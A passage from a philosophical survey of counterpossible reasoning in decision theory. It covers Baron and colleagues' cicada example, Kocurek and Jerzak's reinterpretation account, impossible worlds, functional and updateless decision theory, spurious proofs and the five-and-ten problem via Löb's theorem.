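Baron and colleagues propose evaluating any counterfactual by holding some facts fixed, changing the fact in the antecedent, and following the effects through everything still free to vary. A common mistake is to hold too much fixed. For example, someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 but still holds fixed that it is 12 would conclude that 12 would be 13 and, by subtraction, that 0 would be 1. Baron and colleagues compare this to arguing that if John had worn his blue jacket, green would have been blue, because the jacket he actually wore was green.

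To suppose that 13 is not prime, they give it the factors 2 and 6. If the rest of arithmetic stays the same, 2 × 6 is now both 12 and 13. They propose to remove the contradiction as follows:

1. Make the change while holding some portion of arithmetic fixed.
2. If this produces a contradiction, hold less fixed and try again.
3. Stop at the largest portion that produces no contradiction. If there are several, choose the one that suits the context.

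In this case they replace multiplication with an operation they call multiplication*, which gives the same results except that 2 and 6 yield 13 instead of 12. They hold fixed the mapping between numbers and years, so time has to change along with the arithmetic, and a 13-year interval now divides into six two-year intervals. Cicadas with 13-year cycles would meet predators with two-year and six-year cycles, so cicadas would not evolve 13-year cycles, and the counterfactual is true. If the new factors of 13 had been 19 and 23, the cicadas would have kept their 13-year cycle, because ecological constraints rule out predators with cycles that long. Under this procedure, the truth of the counterfactual therefore depends on which factors 13 has.

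Baron and colleagues also draw the explanation as a graph of the kind researchers use for causes. Each node is a statement with the value 1 for true or 0 for false, and each dependent node takes the lowest value among the nodes that feed into it. "13 is prime" feeds into a node for "13 and 17 are each coprime with both 2 and 3" (coprime numbers share no factor except 1), which feeds into a node for the cicadas' cycles. Setting "13 is prime" to 0 therefore sets the cicada node to 0. One can also set the coprimality node directly, which cuts the links into it, so its value no longer has to agree with the arithmetic that normally determines it. The same method works for "there is a predator with a two-year cycle", because the graph treats mathematical and biological statements alike.

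The answers depend on the equations that the graph's designer writes. In this graph, the cicada node becomes 0 whenever 13 is not prime. This includes the case where the new factors are 19 and 23, for which the procedure gave the opposite answer. Baron and colleagues intend the model to be extremely simplified. A more detailed graph could separate the two cases, but its designer would have to know that they differ.

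Changing one entry in the multiplication table also breaks associativity. Under multiplication*, (2 × 2) × 3 is still 12, but 2 × (2 × 3) is 13. Multiplication* doesn't change addition, so a predator that appears every two years still appears in years 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and misses year 13. It meets the cicadas only if the length of six two-year intervals follows the altered multiplication table instead of ordinary addition.

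Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, objects that the approach changes the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. Tump also objects that the antecedent becomes hard to link to the consequent. Baron and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that a number can keep most of its properties, such as its place between its neighbours, when its factors change. They also think one need only remove the contradictions that matter for the counterfactual. But the sum of six two-year intervals matters here, because it determines whether the predators meet the cicadas.

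A more general difficulty is how to decide what to hold fixed. Numbers map onto many physical quantities besides years. If one held all these mappings fixed, a change in arithmetic might make gravity behave like an inverse-cube law, so that galaxies never formed and there were no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore hold fixed only the mapping between numbers and cicada life cycles. They do not try to justify this choice. They assume that the counterfactuals about cicadas have the truth values they seem to have, and work out what one must hold fixed to get that result. They leave open whether the assumption is right: "And so we pass the buck." This is a fair way to study explanations that biologists already accept, but it doesn't help an agent comparing its options, because the agent doesn't know in advance which counterfactuals about them are true.

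### Changing what the words mean

Baron and colleagues argue that someone who supposes that 13 is not prime is not just imagining that "13" names a different number. They point to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Mathematicians consider what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but they are thinking about the same claim in both cases.

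Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, develop a subtler account based on counterfactuals that change the conventions for using a word. Kocurek illustrates these with Pluto. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, because otherwise many similar objects would have qualified. The sentence "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets" is true if we suppose a different definition. It is false if we keep the present definition and imagine a larger Pluto, since the other objects would be unchanged. Even on the first reading, the sentence is about Pluto and the other objects, not about the word "planet".

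Kocurek and Jerzak apply the same idea to "or" and "not". Intuitionistic logic rejects the law that every statement is either true or not true. So the sentence "If intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis (a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets) would be either true or not true" sounds false. Kocurek and Jerzak argue that it is true if "or" and "not" keep their usual meanings, and false only if one interprets them as an intuitionist would. On their account, one evaluates a counterpossible using pairs, each made up of a world and an interpretation of the language. The counterpossible is true if its consequent is true at all the relevant pairs where its antecedent is true. The worlds in these pairs can all be possible.

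They also proved that an argument is valid on this account exactly when it is valid on the impossible-worlds account, provided its sentences combine basic statements using only "not", "and", "or" and the counterfactual "if". Roughly, this is because a possible world can match an impossible one if we change what these words mean. For example, an impossible world where "A and B" is true but A is false can be matched by a possible world where A is false and B is true, if "and" means what "or" usually means. Similarly, "A and not A" is true in a possible world where A is true if "not" has no effect on the sentence it is attached to.

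Reinterpreting words gives the same logic as using impossible worlds, so anyone who dislikes impossible worlds can do without them. For the same reason, reinterpretation can't restore the rules that Nolan gave up. One can keep a stronger logic for counterfactuals in which the words keep their usual meanings, but according to Kocurek and Jerzak, suppositions about logic then become trivial again. The two accounts differ in more expressive languages.

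To suppose that 13 is not prime, one could interpret "times" as multiplication*. "17 is prime" would remain true, as it should. But reinterpreting "times" has no effect on insects. To conclude that the cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles, one must also choose a world where they evolved differently, and the reason for choosing it has to come from biology. Kocurek and Jerzak designed their account for suppositions about logic and only consider extending it to others, so this limits the account's scope but does not refute it.

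Kocurek uses the account to defend FDT's reliance on impossible suppositions. He thinks the account helps explain how people can know counterpossibles, because people can generally reason about alternative interpretations of words. He concedes that they consider only a few reasonable interpretations out of a vast number, and that what counts as reasonable depends on the context.

### Worlds for limited reasoners

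Each of these accounts leaves a lot to context. A more principled approach might be to allow only the impossibilities that a reasoner could fail to notice, as in Hintikka's worlds with hidden contradictions. Halpern, who adapts the idea of impossible worlds to causal models, gives the example of a world where some 200-digit prime number is not prime. A world where 13 is not prime would be excluded, because any competent reasoner would notice the mistake. The remaining impossible worlds would represent how things might be, as far as a competent but limited reasoner can tell.

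Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience*, proved that no framework of worlds that satisfies certain standard conditions can model moderately competent agents. Any such framework models agents that are either logically omniscient or extremely incompetent.

The difficulty is that long proofs consist of short steps. Call a world closed under obvious steps if, whenever the premises of an obvious inference hold there, the conclusion does too. Suppose such a world contains a hidden contradiction, so that a million obvious steps lead from what holds there to both A and not-A. The conclusion of the first step must hold at the world, then the conclusion of the second, and so on until both A and not-A hold. The two steps of the principle of explosion then give every other statement, so this is the explosion world. In standard logic, chains of elementary steps lead to every logical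 consequence, so if a world closed under those steps contains any contradiction, every statement holds there.

One could drop the requirement of closure but still require each world to be complete, so that for every statement, either it or its negation holds. If every line of the same million-step derivation holds in such a world, the world contains both A and not-A. If not, then at the first line that doesn't hold, the premises hold and, by completeness, so does the line's negation. Either way, the world contains a mistake that anyone could see if they looked in the right place. In the altered arithmetic of Baron and colleagues, for example, 2 × 5 is 10 but 2 × 6 is 13.

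On the usual approach, an agent believes whatever holds at all the worlds it considers possible. If it considers only worlds without contradictions, it believes every consequence of its beliefs. If it also considers worlds with elementary mistakes, it may fail to draw even elementary conclusions.

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, respond by adding time to the account. A competent agent doesn't have to believe every obvious consequence of its beliefs already, as long as it can infer them. Each inference takes some effort, so an agent with limited resources can make a few but not a million. This fits how people reason, and it avoids the collapse because the agent's beliefs at any one time don't have to be closed under obvious steps. Mai (2024) has developed a similar logic.

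We can also give up completeness. A world could contain the laws of arithmetic and the claim that the 200-digit number is not prime, but leave the intermediate calculations undecided. There may then be no short derivation that exposes the contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein suggest using truth assignments that look consistent so far, and these can work in this way. But such a world leaves some questions unanswered, possibly including what an agent would gain from an action.

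Probabilities over impossible worlds raise a further problem. A probability function assigns numbers to sets of worlds. The worlds where A does not hold are exactly those where not-A holds if all the worlds are possible, but these sets can differ if some are impossible, because A and not-A may both hold at a world, or neither may. Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, argues that, under weak assumptions, most of the propositions one can construct from possible and impossible worlds are in an important sense inexpressible.

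The replies about time and incompleteness help a reasoner that has not yet found the contradiction in its supposition. A reasoner that has found it must decide where to place the mistake. Suppose a program provably returns 5 through a series of elementary steps. If it had returned 7, at least one of those steps would have gone differently, and the reasoner has to choose which. The choice affects what it concludes about another program that shares only the first half of the steps, because that program's output may change if the first half changes but stays the same if only the second half does.

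## Can dependence between algorithms be drawn as a graph?

Suppose again that a program which provably returns 5 had returned 7. To work out what else would have been different, a reasoner needs to know which facts depend on the program's output. A graph can record these dependencies in advance, a method that comes from the study of causes. Baron and colleagues drew one for prime numbers and cicadas, and some decision theorists have proposed that agents compare their options using a graph that includes their own algorithm.

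### Intervening on an action

In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable, such as whether the agent cooperates, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to use such graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. An intervention, as he calls such a change, has three steps:

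1. Cut all the arrows that lead into the node.
2. Set the node to its new value.
3. Follow the arrows that lead out of it, recalculate every node they reach, and leave all other nodes alone.

Cutting the incoming arrows separates effects from mere signs. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand cuts the arrow from air pressure to the needle, so the push has no effect on the weather.

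Soares and Fallenstein use interventions to state CDT. The agent intervenes on the node for its own action, once for each option, and takes the option with the highest expected utility. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, no arrow connects the two players' actions. Changing one action therefore doesn't change the other, so defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and has already left. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. No arrow leads from the agent's action to the contents of the opaque box, so under an intervention on the action, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

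Someone still has to draw the graph. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate description of a machine would mention its transistors, not a single thing called "the agent's action". Grouping the transistors into one node may leave out something important. For example, the agent might overheat if it chose an action that needs a lot of computation, and a graph that shows only the action would omit this.

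### Intervening on an algorithm

Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed changing the output of the agent's algorithm instead of its physical action. In the game against a copy, the graph gets an extra node for this output, with an arrow to each player's action. Setting the node to "defect" makes both players defect, which is worth 1 to the agent, while setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, which is worth 2. The idea is part of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and the basis of functional decision theory (FDT).

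Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give this formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph, x is what it has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. "Do" marks an intervention, and E is the expected value after it. "FDT" appears on both sides, but this isn't circular, because on the right it only labels the node in the agent's model that stands for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. A model can include such a label before anyone has worked out the output, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

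In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor uses an accurate model of the agent's algorithm, so the algorithm's output affects the prediction. If the output is "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and the agent can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the output is "both boxes", the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and the agent can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So an agent that follows FDT takes one box.

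EDT also favours one box here, but it disagrees with FDT about correlations that don't arise from the algorithm. In the smoking lesion problem, a version of the earlier harmless habit case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion doesn't depend on what the agent's algorithm returns, so intervening on the algorithm doesn't change the probability of cancer. An agent that follows FDT therefore smokes, while EDT can recommend giving up.

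Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intervening on the action can lead an agent to ignore what it knows. In their example, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death predicts perfectly and will be wherever it goes. For a dollar, the agent can buy a truly random coin, and letting the coin decide would give it a 50 per cent chance of escaping. It values its life at a million dollars. Suppose the agent thinks it will probably flee, and so that Death is probably in Aleppo. Intervening on its action doesn't change where Death is, so staying seems to offer a better than even chance of survival, and the coin doesn't seem worth a dollar. Yet the agent knows that it will die without the coin. Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that most causal decision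 theorists would not agree that their theory gets such cases wrong.

Kocurek writes FDT without a graph, using imaging. To image a probability function on a supposition is to give each state the probability that it would obtain if the supposition were true. With a double bar for imaging, the expected utility of an act a becomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(s ‖ my algorithm returns a) × U(a and s)

This supposition is a counterpossible for every act but one. Randomising does not avoid the problem. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that an algorithm that decides to toss a coin still reaches that decision deterministically.

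Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They first consider an operator that would revise an agent's probabilities on any mathematical supposition. With it, one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if there were only finitely many twin primes. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they require the agent to have a graph that shows how changing a logical fact would affect everything else. FDT's formula therefore needs no general theory of counterpossibles, but only because whoever supplies the graph has already answered the counterpossible questions that matter.

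### An opponent who copies the agent 80 per cent of the time

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the graph they want with an opponent that is an imperfect copy of the agent. The opponent takes the same action as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite action otherwise. Arrows lead to the opponent's action from the output of the agent's algorithm and from a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses that output. The payoffs are the same as before.

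| Output of the agent's algorithm | Opponent copies (0.8) | Opponent reverses (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation is therefore better by 0.2 when we intervene on the algorithm, but defection is still better by 1 when we intervene on the action.

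The 80 per cent figure is compatible with more than one graph. Suppose that the opponent knows nothing about the agent's algorithm, and that the two tend to match only because they grew up in the same town, where people have similar habits. Thousands of recorded games might show exactly the same frequencies as before. But the graph would have no arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, so FDT would recommend defecting. EDT would give 1.6 and 1.4 in both cases, because it uses only the frequencies.

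The same is true of predictors. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although this recommendation is supposed to be a main reason for adopting it. That would follow if most predictors relied on outward signs, such as the agent's age or nationality, which can correlate with its choice even if the predictor has no model of its algorithm. A defender of FDT can accept this and liken such predictors to the lesion, but then an agent that knows only how often a predictor is right does not know enough to apply FDT.

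### Where the arrows come from

Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has explained how to find an algorithm's instances in a physical description of the world. A description of atoms or transistors doesn't label the parts that carry out a given algorithm, and an opponent might run the agent's algorithm in obscured code. They note that people have done something vaguely similar in some restricted settings. But even a reliable way to detect exact copies would not produce the graph for the 80 per cent copy.

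MacAskill goes further and denies that there is any real fact about whether a particular physical process implements a given algorithm. Suppose a machine is just like the agent except that the labels on its two buttons are swapped, so that it defects when the agent cooperates and vice versa. It could be described as running the same algorithm with different labels, or as running a different algorithm. The graph can be drawn without deciding between these descriptions, because it only has to show that one output depends on the other. Under either description, the agent gets 0 for cooperating with this machine and 3 for defecting.

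When a process only roughly resembles the agent's algorithm, it may be unclear whether to draw an arrow. MacAskill objects that what is rational for the agent could then depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. Small changes can also alter a causal graph, since cutting a thin wire can remove an arrow. But an experimenter can test the wire by sending a current through it, and nobody has described a comparable test for whether two processes share an algorithm.

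Soares and Fallenstein also concede that nobody has explained how altering one mathematical fact should alter others that never mention it. For example, suppose the agent's program cooperates if a certain number N is prime, which it is. The other player's program, which a stranger wrote, also cooperates if N is prime. Neither program refers to the other. Here are two ways to draw the graph:

- "N is prime" has an arrow to each program's output. Setting the agent's output to "defect" cuts the arrow from "N is prime" to that output, and the other player still cooperates. Defecting is worth 3.
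- The two programs are versions of one algorithm, so a single node for its output has an arrow to each player's action. Setting this node to "defect" makes both players defect. Defecting is worth 1.

Cooperating is worth 2 in both graphs, while defecting is worth more than that in the first and less in the second, so the agent should defect if the first graph is right and cooperate if the second is. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably choose the second, because they hold that two systems computing the same function both depend on that function. But the stranger's program might share only the primality test and apply other conditions as well. The two programs would then compute different functions with a step in common, and we can't tell from the rule about identical functions whether the stranger's output would change.

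Pearl developed methods for discovering causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no comparable method exists for the wider kind of dependence they need, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Experiments, for example, are hard to adapt because nobody can make an algorithm return a different output on the same input in the way an experimenter can push a barometer needle. Installing a different algorithm in the machine only shows what happens when the machine runs something else.

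Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. They also think an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change, and that people already answer such questions fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians helps only an agent that doesn't yet know its own output. The point about people is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that they are reasoning about impossibilities. Someone who wonders how others would treat them if they were less trustworthy is imagining a possible situation, in which they are a different kind of person.

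### Schwarz's objections to impossible suppositions

One of Schwarz's worries about supposing a mathematical falsehood is that an agent might do it as mathematicians do in the proof that there is no largest prime, where they accept even contradictory consequences. The agent would then conclude that if its algorithm returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The graph avoids this problem because an intervention recalculates only the nodes that the arrows reach, rather than deriving everything that follows from the supposition, so it would never produce the round square.

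The agent's probabilities may also stop obeying the axioms of probability. Let H be the false statement that the agent's algorithm returns "defect". Schwarz assumes that an agent supposing H remains certain of elementary mathematics, such as the axioms of PA, since "all bets are off" if it is no longer sure whether 0 = 1. But the axioms of PA entail that H is false. Whatever follows from a certainty must be certain, so not-H should have a probability of 1. H also has a probability of 1, because the agent is supposing it. The two probabilities add up to 2, but the axioms of probability require them to add up to 1.

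This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and judgments of likelihood. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes suppositions keep the agent's probabilities coherent. A graph can make the probabilities of the algorithm's possible outputs add up to 1 by treating the output as a variable that could have either value, regardless of what PA proves about it. But the probabilities then no longer respect all the logical relations among the facts that the variables represent.

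Schwarz also asks how much of the algorithm's behaviour in other decision problems the agent should hold fixed when it supposes that FDT had returned a different action in this one. The formula gives each observation its own node, so one can change the output for one observation without changing the others. But if the graph's designer connects those nodes, the agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

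The supposition also applies to other people who use the same algorithm. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there would be a significant chance that he would not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

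### Supposing that one had a different algorithm

Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem. This is possible, since such agents could exist. Kocurek accepts CDT, but he makes a similar suggestion in his first reply on behalf of FDT. He distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm". Suppose the winning lottery number is 12. Someone who asks what would have happened if the winning number had been odd is asking about a different number winning, not about 12 being odd. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can mean whatever algorithm the agent would have had. On that reading, "If my decision algorithm had returned 'defect'" is an ordinary counterfactual about having a different algorithm.

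Kocurek thinks the flexible reading is arguably enough to give the answers that defenders of FDT want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. It also suits most people better, since they don't know exactly which algorithm they use. An agent with that uncertainty must account for it when calculating expected utility, and this reading lets it do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as if that function had behaved differently, which is another impossible supposition. But a predictor that examines the agent predicts whatever algorithm it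 finds, so if the agent had had a different algorithm at the time, the predictor would have examined that one, and nothing impossible would have happened.

Their objection is more convincing when the other party is a twin. Yudkowsky and Soares consider two species that independently develop the same decision theory on different sides of the universe. If one agent's algorithm had been different, its distant twin would still have had the original one, so Kocurek's flexible reading favours defection. For twins made in the same factory, the answer depends on whether one also supposes that the factory made both differently. On the fixed reading, both twins' actions change in either case, because the supposition is about the algorithm they share.

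The two readings also give different answers in Schwarz's example of the father. On Kocurek's first reply, if the son had a different algorithm, the father would still have had his own, so the son has no reason to have children in order to exist. This removes one of the stranger consequences of FDT, but it also removes the reason to cooperate with a distant twin, so defenders of FDT who want that cooperation still need the impossible supposition.

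Kocurek identifies the assumption that makes the two readings equivalent, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the algorithm that the agent actually has. The assumption is:

P(my algorithm is δ ‖ my algorithm returns a) = P(my algorithm is δ ‖ δ returns a) = 1

In other words, the agent is certain that it would still have had δ whatever the output had been. This certainty conflicts with Nolan's condition on the ranking of impossible worlds. Kocurek thinks few people have such certainty, though someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might also have it if they were convinced of one theory and certain of following it whatever it recommended. The certainty may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, which are the agents FDT's inventors had in mind.

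Knowing one's algorithm is not enough to make the assumption true. An agent that has read its own code can still suppose that it had different code, just as people who know where they were born can ask what their lives would have been like if they had been born elsewhere. Counterfactual Robustness requires the agent to keep its actual code fixed under the supposition, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this without explaining why. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of deliberation suggests a reason. They think the agent should ask what would happen if "this very decision process" reached a different conclusion, because it is using that process to decide. Someone who finds this persuasive will want to keep the code fixed even for agents that are unsure what their code is.

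### The agent's "not" and the theorist's

Kocurek's second reply is for agents that do need the impossible supposition. He begins with a simplified version of Schwarz's worry about probability. If an agent supposes "A and not A", both A and not-A seem to get a probability of 1, but under the axioms the probability of not-A must be 1 minus the probability of A. Kocurek argues that this worry confuses two meanings of "not". The "not" in the agent's own thinking may behave strangely under an impossible supposition, but the "not" that theorists use to state the axioms always behaves classically.

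He therefore uses two sets of symbols. The agent's "not" and "and" are ¬ and ∧, and the theorist's are − and ∩. In the theorist's sense, −A is true at a world exactly when A is not true there. Now suppose that all the probability goes to worlds where both A and ¬A hold. Then:

- P(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, because the agent's contradiction holds at all these worlds.
- P(A ∩ −A) = 0, because A cannot both hold and fail to hold at the same world.
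- P(A) = 1 and P(−A) = 0, which add up to 1 as the axioms require.

The same distinction lets a theorist describe an intuitionist, who may be less than certain of A ∨ ¬A, where ∨ is the agent's "or". The probability that A either holds or does not hold, in the theorist's sense, is still 1. The distinction also answers Schwarz's version of the worry. An agent can be certain of PA while supposing that its algorithm returns "defect", as long as the worlds it considers don't obey every inference from PA. H and ¬H may even both hold at those worlds, because ¬H no longer means that H fails to hold.

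So imaging on a contradiction can produce a probability function, but that doesn't guarantee the agent can use it to choose between options. If imaging gave all the probability to the explosion world, where every statement is true, every set of worlds that includes this world would have a probability of 1 and every other set would have a probability of 0. This satisfies the axioms, but the agent would learn nothing about its options, because it would receive every possible payoff at that world. To calculate an expected utility, it also needs each world to have a single payoff, which the axioms don't guarantee.

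Kocurek recognises that this leaves open how an agent should assign probabilities to counterpossibles. He suggests using his and Jerzak's account, which is based on reinterpreting words, but it depends on which interpretations count as reasonable. With the two programs that test whether N is prime, one could interpret the name of the agent's algorithm so that only the agent's output changes, or so that the stranger's output changes too. Someone would still have to decide which interpretation is reasonable, just as someone had to choose between the two graphs.

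Kocurek doubts that any one graph or similarity ordering works in every case, and suggests developing different ones for different applications. Designers might even let artificial agents learn which ones yield the most utility in typical situations. But what the agents learn would depend on how the designers measure success, as Schwarz shows with a case of blackmail. Paying the blackmailer a dollar would save the victim from ruin, and the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Among agents already being blackmailed, those that follow CDT and pay do better than those that follow FDT and refuse. If one also counts the occasions when the blackmailer leaves an agent alone because it would refuse, agents that follow FDT may do better. Designers who count only the agents being blackmailed will therefore favour graphs in which the blackmailer's decision stays fixed, while those who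 count both kinds of occasion will favour graphs in which it depends on the agent's algorithm.

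## Can an agent find the consequences of an action by proving them?

An agent that uses a graph relies on someone having drawn the arrows correctly. But if the environment is a program and the agent is part of it, the agent may not need a graph. It could read the code and try to prove what the program returns if the agent takes a given action. The proof has to account for every copy of the agent and every prediction about it, so nobody needs to find these in advance and connect them with arrows.

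The idea comes from work on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009. Besides intervening on its algorithm, an agent that follows UDT chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent chooses its policy before it updates on what it has observed. Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters with a case of blackmail. A researcher who can perfectly predict a stock-trading agent has written a computer virus that, if released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the agent is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing. But an agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus, so refusing is the better policy.

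In Dai's version of UDT, the agent scores each policy by expected utility conditional on the algorithm following it. As in EDT, this fails for any option that the agent is certain it won't take. Proof-based versions of UDT use proofs instead of conditional expectations.

### The algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein's version involves two programs. A() is the agent's algorithm, which returns an action. E() is the environment, which contains the agent and returns an outcome. If we leave observations aside, so that a policy is just an action, the algorithm is:

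```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o":
            return a
return the first action on the list
```

The "if" inside the quotation marks is the "if" of elementary logic, so the sentence is true whenever A() doesn't return a.

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the possible outcomes for the agent are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search goes as follows:

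1. Does cooperating lead to 3? If A() returns "cooperate", the copy cooperates too, and the outcome is 2. There seems to be no proof.
2. Does defecting lead to 3? If A() returns "defect", the copy defects too, and the outcome is 1. Again there seems to be no proof.
3. Does cooperating lead to 2? PA proves that it does, so the algorithm returns "cooperate".

The proof in the last step needs only the fact that both moves are the output of A(). The agent would still cooperate with a copy rewritten in another programming language, provided PA could prove the two versions equivalent.

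The algorithm also gives the answer that Soares and Fallenstein want in the blackmail case, where the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. PA can prove that a policy of refusing leads to 0, so the agent refuses. A policy of paying doesn't lead to 0, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus.

However, the first two steps of the prisoner's dilemma search need more justification. Suppose PA could prove that the agent defects. Then "A() returns 'cooperate'" would contradict a theorem, and by the principle of explosion PA would also prove that cooperating leads to 3. This would be a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action would lead to some outcome that succeeds only because the agent does not take the action.

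### Judging other programs

Spurious proofs make the algorithm unreliable when it evaluates a program other than itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. Suppose the algorithm checks Med before High. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. The algorithm therefore picks Med as the best action. If it had checked High first, it would have picked High, which is correct, but only because of another spurious proof.

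The problem also affects more complex programs, because PA proves the output of every ordinary program that halts and so refutes every action the program doesn't take. If a program fails to get the best outcome, the algorithm recommends the first action on the list that the program doesn't take, whatever that action would have led to. In the earlier example, a player cooperates because a certain number N is prime. PA proves that N is prime, so it proves that this player doesn't defect, and therefore that defecting leads to 3. It would prove this even if the other player were an exact copy.

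Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and how complex a decision algorithm must be to count as one. They wanted a general definition of the best action available to an agent. Even if it makes no sense to ask what a rock should have done, the proof-based definition also fails for every ordinary program that could have done better.

### Why the algorithm works on itself

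The algorithm does much better when it is also the agent, so that A() is a program searching for proofs about its own output. Suppose PA proves that A() doesn't return some action a. By explosion, PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome. The algorithm checks the best outcome before any other, so at that stage it must return something. There are two possibilities:

- It returns a. But PA proved that it doesn't, so PA has proved something false.
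- It returns another action, b, because PA proves that b leads to the best outcome. Since the agent really does take b, it really gets the best outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein rule out the first possibility by appealing to the consistency of PA. So either the agent gets the best outcome there is, or PA refutes none of its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent can't get 3, so PA refutes neither action. PA proves that cooperating leads to 2 and defecting to 1. If it also proved that one of them leads to 3, it would have proved two different outcomes for the same action and so refuted that action. The proofs that seemed to be missing from the first two steps therefore don't exist.

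The argument requires PA to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Few mathematicians doubt this, but it is a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove something false. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't return a, and the agent then returns a. This gives a contradiction within PA only if PA also proves that the agent returns a. PA may be unable to prove this, because the agent's choice depends partly on there being no proofs in favour of actions earlier on the list, and PA often can't prove that something has no proof.

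### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. The environment is a program that returns whatever the agent takes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, describes an agent that gets this wrong:

```
search for a proof of some sentence of the form
    "if A() = 5, then E() = x, and if A() = 10, then E() = y"
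    where x is greater than y
if the search finds one, return 5
otherwise, return 10
```

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because the agent takes the $5 only if it has proved that the $5 is better, and one would expect no such proof to exist.

The reason is a theorem about provability that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it also proves P itself.

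To see why, take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". (We can construct such a self-referential sentence with the methods Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems.) Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P". PA also proves that L is provable, because the proof of L can be checked in PA. So PA proves P, and since we are assuming that P is true if it is provable, P is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. This whole argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves L. It then also proves that L is provable, and therefore proves P.

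Now let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then E() = 5, and if A() = 10, then E() = 0". The derivation is:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. P has the form that the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so the search succeeds.
3. The agent therefore returns 5.
4. The environment returns whatever the agent takes, so E() = 5. This makes the first half of P true.
5. The agent doesn't return 10. This makes the second half of P true as well, because an implication with a false "if" part is true.
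6. So P is true.
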